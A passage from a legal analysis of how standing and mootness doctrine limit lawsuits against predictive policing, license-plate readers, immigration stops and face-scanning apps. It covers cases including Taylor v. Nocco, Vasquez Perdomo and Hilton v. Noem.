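Predictive policing uses data and scores to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved, and it can also cause continuing harm. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of people it expected to commit more crimes. A 2020 *Tampa Bay Times* investigation found that people received points for being suspects and for arrests, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges. Their scores rose further if they missed a court date, violated probation or appeared in five police reports, even as a witness or a victim. Analysts then chose names from the highest scorers.

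Deputies went to these people's homes, often without any particular crime to investigate. The newspaper counted more than 12,500 of these checks on nearly 1,000 people in about five years, an average of roughly a dozen visits each. Deputies went to one 15-year-old's home at least 21 times in about five months. They also questioned relatives and wrote tickets for overgrown grass and missing house numbers.

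The Institute for Justice sued the Pasco County sheriff in 2021 on behalf of four residents, in *Taylor v. Nocco*. Deputies had targeted Dalanea Taylor herself, and had visited Robert Jones, Tammy Heilman and Darlene Deegan because of their sons. The four were in a much stronger position than Dillon, who would be wrongly arrested again only if a whole chain of mistakes recurred. In Pasco County, a name on the list was itself the reason for the next visit, and the sheriff's office had told deputies to make these visits. That is close to White's second showing, official authorization, and there was also evidence that the police would return to the same people. Obeying the law did not protect the four, since deputies came whether or not there was a new offense.

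The argument still depends on the plaintiffs remaining targets. A former deputy told the newspaper that the aim was to make people's lives miserable "until they move or sue". A family that moved out of the county would escape the visits, but it would also lose its best evidence that deputies would return, and probably its standing to seek an injunction.

In 2023 the sheriff's office said in court filings that it had discontinued the program. The case settled in December 2024. The office admitted that it had violated the plaintiffs' constitutional rights and paid them $105,000.

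### When a program ends during the lawsuit

Ending a program can make a request for an injunction moot, meaning that the court no longer has a live dispute to decide. To establish standing, plaintiffs must show at the start of a case that future injury is likely. If the defendant later stops the conduct voluntarily, the burden shifts to the defendant to show that it cannot reasonably be expected to start again.

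The Supreme Court applied this test strictly to a government list in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). The government had removed Yonas Fikre from the No Fly List and declared that it would not put him back based on the information it then had. The Court held unanimously that this did not make the case moot, because the government could still list him again for doing the same things in the future. A sheriff who stops using a predictive list could face the same objection, since the office can rebuild a list from its own records within days. The Pasco plaintiffs also sought damages, and those claims would not become moot even if the program ended.

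Schmidt and Arrington would be in a weaker position if Norfolk took its cameras down. Baltimore's stored images kept that case from becoming moot, but Norfolk generally deletes its photographs after 21 days, so within a month the only data left for a judge to protect might be what officers had downloaded. This could happen in many places, since Crow's Nest cites a count of more than 100 local governments that have paused or ended contracts with Flock. Residents who persuade a city council to do so may never get a ruling that binds the next council.

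### Suing in state court

Article III limits only federal courts, so a state can let its own courts hear suits by people who would lack standing under *Lyons* or *Clapper*. California, for example, lets local taxpayers sue to stop illegal government spending without showing that the spending injured them personally.

In *SIREN v. San Jose*, two nonprofits used the state's courts to challenge warrantless police searches of data stored from the city's nearly 500 plate readers. Federal judges had refused to hear the same claim from ordinary drivers in Norfolk and Illinois. A trial court dismissed the suit on the merits in October 2026. Nishar and Crocker (2026), in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, announce an appeal and argue that the court ignored Supreme Court decisions about how much location data reveals when police accumulate it over time.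 They work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the two groups with the ACLU of Northern California.

States can also set their own injury requirements. California's plate-reader statute lets people sue if a violation has "harmed" them, and in July 2026 a state appeals court held that this means actual harm. A California driver who knows only that cameras have recorded his plate may therefore be unable to sue under the statute, even though a federal court that followed *Schmidt* would give him standing to challenge the recording under the Constitution.

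## Face-scanning apps and immigration stops: proving a policy that will reach the plaintiffs again

In June 2025, federal immigration agents began raiding car washes, bus stops, farms and Home Depot parking lots around Los Angeles. Four organizations sued, along with five men whom agents had stopped, and Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong temporarily barred stops made without reasonable suspicion. On September 8 the Supreme Court put her order on hold in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*. Justice Kavanaugh (2025) explained his vote, three justices dissented, and the rest of the majority gave no reasons. The case concerns stops rather than software, but Kavanaugh's opinion shows how a current justice reads *Lyons*. Anyone who asks a court to restrict the face-scanning apps that immigration agents now carry will have to answer his argument.

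### How likely was another stop?

Frimpong's order barred agents from stopping someone based solely on one or more of four factors: apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, being at a place such as a car wash or bus stop, and the person's type of work.

Kavanaugh thought the plaintiffs probably lacked standing, for the same reason as Lyons. Agents had stopped them before, but the plaintiffs had "no good basis to believe" that agents would unlawfully stop them again, let alone soon. He also argued that because immigration officers draw on experience and a variety of factors, the officer who next stopped one of these men might have some additional reason, even if the government had a policy of relying on the four factors alone. He also thought the government might win on the merits, because the four factors together could amount to reasonable suspicion.

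Justice Sotomayor replied that the plaintiffs only had to go to work to be at risk. Each of them fitted the profile, agents had already seized each of them because of it, and they would almost certainly return to the same places. Agents had visited one car wash in Whittier four times in nine days. On one visit, they drove away with Jorge Hernandez Viramontes, a US citizen who worked there, after he told them he was a citizen and showed his driver's license. They brought him back about 20 minutes later. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss the Second Amended Complaint* (2026) summarizes allegations that another group of agents raided the car wash soon afterwards.

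The repeat visits matter so much because they suggest a higher risk than the average Latino resident faced. Agents made nearly 2,800 arrests in about a month in a district of about 20 million residents, nearly 47% of them Latino. Even if every person arrested was Latino, the average Latino resident's risk of arrest was roughly 1 in 3,400 a month, or 1 in 280 over a year at that pace. Stops were more common than arrests, but a court applying *Lyons* strictly could still call the average person's risk speculative. It would be harder to say that about a man after agents had raided his workplace four times in nine days. Sotomayor's argument is weaker for the three plaintiffs whom agents seized at a Pasadena bus stop, since the repeat visits she cites were elsewhere. However, a claim can go ahead if one plaintiff has standing.

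At that stage, little evidence supported Kavanaugh's point about additional factors. Frimpong had found that agents were making stops on the four factors alone, and the government did not dispute this when it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to suspend her order. In *Working While Brown is the New Driving While Black* (Dorf on Law, 2025), the law professor Michael Dorf accepts that Kavanaugh was entitled to rely on *Lyons*, as the Court's liberal justices have also done. But he objects that these plaintiffs, unlike Lyons, could predict their next encounter with the police.

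The concurrence does not bind lower courts, because Kavanaugh wrote only for himself. He was also deciding only whether the government had a "fair prospect" of winning later. Sotomayor pointed out that nobody can tell whether the other justices in the majority were concerned about standing, the merits or the breadth of the order. But the Court has told lower courts to take its interim orders into account in similar cases, so Frimpong could not easily have issued the same order again on the same evidence. The plaintiffs did not ask her to, and at their request the Ninth Circuit returned part of the appeal in October 2025 so that she could dissolve the original order, according to Justice Action Center's *Vasquez Perdomo v. Noem*. They then began collecting more evidence.

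### The second Los Angeles injunction

The plaintiffs' lawyers spent months obtaining government records and questioning agents under oath. ACLU SoCal's *Government's Own Records Reveal Racial Profiling in Federal Immigration Stops* describes internal directives that encouraged agents to make more arrests. In October 2026 Frimpong issued a preliminary injunction. She found that the plaintiffs would probably prove that the government has a policy of stopping people because they look Latino, or Latino and working-class.

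The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Amended Order Granting in Part Stop/Arrest Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) opens with statements by agents. One asked colleagues to send his team wherever they saw "tonks", a slur for migrants. Another testified that Border Patrol agents chase people who run from them "whether they're targets or not". A third said his team checked one location because an agent's friend thought there was a high probability of finding "aliens" there. Matthews (2026) reports in *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California* that Judge Frimpong also cited body-camera footage and patrols that had no specific targets.

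The government answered that it trains agents to follow the law. White had accepted a similar answer in *Lyons*, based on the police manual. Frimpong rejected the government's answer, citing a "mountain of evidence" that agents do not follow the law in practice. She had already distinguished *Lyons* in 2025, reasoning that Los Angeles had no overarching policy of choking people like Lyons, whereas the immigration stops resulted from an overarching policy. The new evidence supports that distinction much better than the 21 written statements she had then.

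The injunction applies to Los Angeles and six other counties, except at ports of entry and checkpoints. Its central term, quoted in MyNewsLA's *Federal Judge Grants Injunction Against DHS from Conducting Stops without Suspicion* (2026), requires agents to consider all the circumstances and bars them from relying solely on whether someone appears Latino and low-income or working-class. An agent who also has a legitimate reason for suspicion can still make the stop. This addresses Kavanaugh's worry about lawful stops, but it means that each dispute over compliance will depend on why an agent stopped a particular person.

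The order is not a final finding that the policy exists. The government had appealed by October 30, and it is unclear whether a higher court has since paused the injunction.

### What the Oregon injunction does about the apps

Immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan a person's face and search government databases for a match. In October 2025, agents stopped a van of farmworkers in Woodburn, Oregon, and arrested a woman identified by her initials in the lawsuit *M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley*. An officer testified that the team had decided where to look partly by using ELITE, an app from the data company Palantir that maps people the government may want to deport. When agents scanned the woman's face with Mobile Fortify, it returned two different names.

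In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered agents in Oregon not to arrest people without a warrant unless they have probable cause to believe that the person is likely to escape before they can get one. The injunction does not restrict the software, so agents may still use ELITE to pick a neighborhood and Mobile Fortify to identify the people they find there. Even after a match, they must assess whether the person is likely to escape before making a warrantless arrest.

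The arrests were the injury, and the apps were evidence of how they came about. To get an order against Mobile Fortify itself, a plaintiff would have to show that agents are likely to scan him again and that the scan breaks the law even if no unlawful arrest follows. Proving that another scan is likely resembles the Norfolk drivers' problem with database queries, because an agent decides whom to scan. A worker at a car wash that agents keep raiding would have an easier time proving it.

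Challenging the missing assessment also has an advantage over challenging the reasons for a stop. If agents routinely skip a legally required step, the next warrantless arrest will probably be unlawful whatever else the agent knew about the person, which makes Kavanaugh's argument about additional factors much weaker. Lawyers used the same approach in Washington, D.C., where a judge barred a similar practice in *Escobar Molina v. Department of Homeland Security*, which Brett discusses. Frimpong issued her own injunction against such arrests in September 2026. ACLU SoCal's *Federal Court Blocks Unlawful Warrantless Immigration Arrests in Southern California* (2026) quotes her finding that agents were "regularly abstaining" from the assessment and the arrests were not "isolated instances of agents going rogue".

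### Observers in Maine

*Hilton v. Noem*, now *Hilton v. Mullin*, directly challenges the collection of data. Elinor Hilton and three other Maine residents recorded immigration agents at work in public. According to Protect Democracy, which helped bring the lawsuit, agents threatened them and called them "domestic terrorists" (*Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that agents violate the First Amendment by scanning and storing observers' faces and license plates to punish them for watching. They want to represent other Maine residents whose information agents collected for the same reason.

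The plaintiffs asked for a temporary restraining order on the day the case began, February 23, 2026. The judge refused a month later because they had not proved that the government had a policy of retaliating against observers or kept a database of them. The Department of Homeland Security also disavowed the conduct they described, which put them in much the same position as Lyons, since the department could blame individual agents. The ruling is frustrating for people who cannot look inside the department's databases, but a judge ruling at the start of a case has little other evidence. The Los Angeles plaintiffs needed months of access to government records to show that agents' practice differed from their training.

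The Maine case has since become stronger. Border officers stopped two of the plaintiffs at the Canadian border months after the two had observed agents in Portland, and their lawyers say the earlier encounter was the reason. If they can prove this, they will have evidence that the government kept a record of them and that officers elsewhere acted on it. The plaintiffs also claim a constitutional right to observe agents, which is what attracts the agents' attention. If they go on observing, they can bring about the next encounter themselves, as Lorie Smith could in *303 Creative* and Lyons could not. They moved for a preliminary injunction on October 2, 2026, and the court appears not to have ruled by late November.

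### Can thousands of people add up their risks?

A policy may be almost certain to injure someone in a large group even when each person's risk is small. Lawyers try to use this by suing on behalf of an organization's members or by bringing a class action, in which named plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position.

An organization can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them would have standing, the lawsuit fits the organization's purpose, and the members do not need to take part individually. The Coalition for Humane Immigrant Rights, a plaintiff in Los Angeles, has about 50,000 members across California. If they all lived in the Los Angeles district and faced the average risk calculated above, agents would arrest about 15 of them a month. That estimate is not enough for standing, because the Supreme Court held by five votes to four in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*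 (2009) that an organization has to identify a member who faces harm, not just show a statistical likelihood that some unnamed member will suffer it.

Membership therefore helps mainly because a large organization is more likely to include someone with strong evidence. The Los Angeles Worker Center Network, another plaintiff, alleges that agents have detained dozens of car wash workers who belong to one of its member groups, and it names one of the workers. An organization can also keep a case going when an individual moves away or the government deports him.

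Brett would go further in class actions and have judges ask whether the policy is likely to injure the class, because she thinks the named plaintiffs represent the risk to every member as well as to themselves. The rules for class actions against government policies exist to let people combine their claims against a widespread wrong. Courts already look beyond the named plaintiff when they consider mootness. A certified class's claims can survive even if the named plaintiff no longer has a stake in them.

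The obstacle is *O'Shea*, a class action in which the Court held that if no named plaintiff has a live dispute with the defendants, none of them can seek relief for the class. The mootness rule does not get around this, because it only keeps alive a case that somebody had standing to start. Brett concedes that the Supreme Court has not adopted her approach. She points to successful class actions over prison medical care and foster care, but these are imperfect comparisons. Prisoners and foster children live under the challenged system every day, so they can often show a continuing injury without relying on the risk to anyone else.

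*Ortega Melendres v. Arpaio* (2012) helps her more. Latino motorists challenged patrols by the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona. The Ninth Circuit held that they had standing because the sheriff's official policy made future injury likely enough, even though the likelihood of another stop for any one plaintiff "may not be 'high'". The ruling binds federal judges in California and Oregon, and Kavanaugh did not mention it. Under the ruling, plaintiffs who prove a policy need to show less risk of future injury, but the named plaintiffs must still be among the people the policy affects.

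Class certification also affects the remedy. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited injunctions to what the plaintiffs need for complete relief. Frimpong justified her first, district-wide order by reasoning that agents who seize people before asking questions would not check whether someone was a plaintiff. In October 2026 she also certified part of a class, which gives her a firmer basis for protecting people who never sued.

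### Damages against federal agents

Kavanaugh added in a footnote that the plaintiffs have standing to seek damages for any unlawful stop. He was right, but a plaintiff also needs a law that allows the claim. Section 1983, which Lyons used, covers people acting under state authority and does not ordinarily apply to federal agents.

In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed a man to seek damages from federal narcotics agents for an unlawful search and arrest, although no statute provided for it. The Court has since refused almost every request to extend that decision, including one in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that involved an excessive-force claim against a Border Patrol agent. Brett cites scholarship describing the *Bivens* remedy as nearly obsolete.

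A person whom agents wrongly arrest may be able to sue the United States for damages under the Federal Tort Claims Act. He must first file a claim with the agency, and a judge then decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The claim depends on state law about wrongs such as false imprisonment and battery, so he could win without any court ruling that the agents' practice is unconstitutional. Such a suit therefore puts much less pressure on a federal agency than Robert Williams's lawsuit put on Detroit.

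The lack of a good damages claim weakens one of the reasons behind *Lyons*, which treated damages as an important alternative to an injunction, but it does not give anyone standing. The majority in *Clapper* said that courts should not find standing merely because nobody else could sue. The lack of a damages claim is more useful against Justice White's second ground, that Lyons had shown no irreparable injury, since an injury is harder to repair when the victim may never receive compensation.

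### The evidence that made the difference

In the *Hussen PI decision* (2026), a federal judge found that immigration authorities had likely maintained unconstitutional policies in Minnesota, but he refused an injunction in March because the plaintiffs had not shown the "certainly impending" injury needed for standing. He held that even if they had standing, they were unlikely to suffer irreparable harm in the immediate future, largely because the government had greatly reduced its operations in the state. In the Los Angeles case, by contrast, Sotomayor could point to the government's stated intention to continue the raids.

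The Minnesota ruling gives the government an incentive to scale back an operation before a judge rules. If the court had treated the reduction as a question of mootness, the government would have had the burden of proof. Because the plaintiffs were requesting a preliminary injunction, they had to show that the danger remained.

Written instructions can help establish both a policy and its timing. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security began screening large amounts of data to list people it suspected of voting illegally, and planned to question them at their homes. It told agents in writing to hurry before the November elections and to prioritize nine named states, including California. A whistleblower made the program public, and two nurses' unions won an injunction. The Ninth Circuit refused to suspend the injunction while the government appealed in *California Nurses Association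 v. Mullin* (2026).

Statements by officials can serve a similar purpose. Before Frimpong issued her first order, a Border Patrol chief said his agents might well return to MacArthur Park. Afterward, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem promised that "none of" the government's operations would change. These remarks made it harder to argue that the raids were over or that agents were acting on their own. The department was more careful in Maine, where it disavowed the threats and the plaintiffs lost their first request.

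Repeat encounters are the best evidence connecting a policy to a particular plaintiff, so the visits to the Whittier car wash are stronger evidence than the total number of arrests. For someone challenging Mobile Fortify, the closest equivalent would be records showing that agents had scanned his face more than once. The government holds those records, so he may need to get past a motion to dismiss before he can see them.
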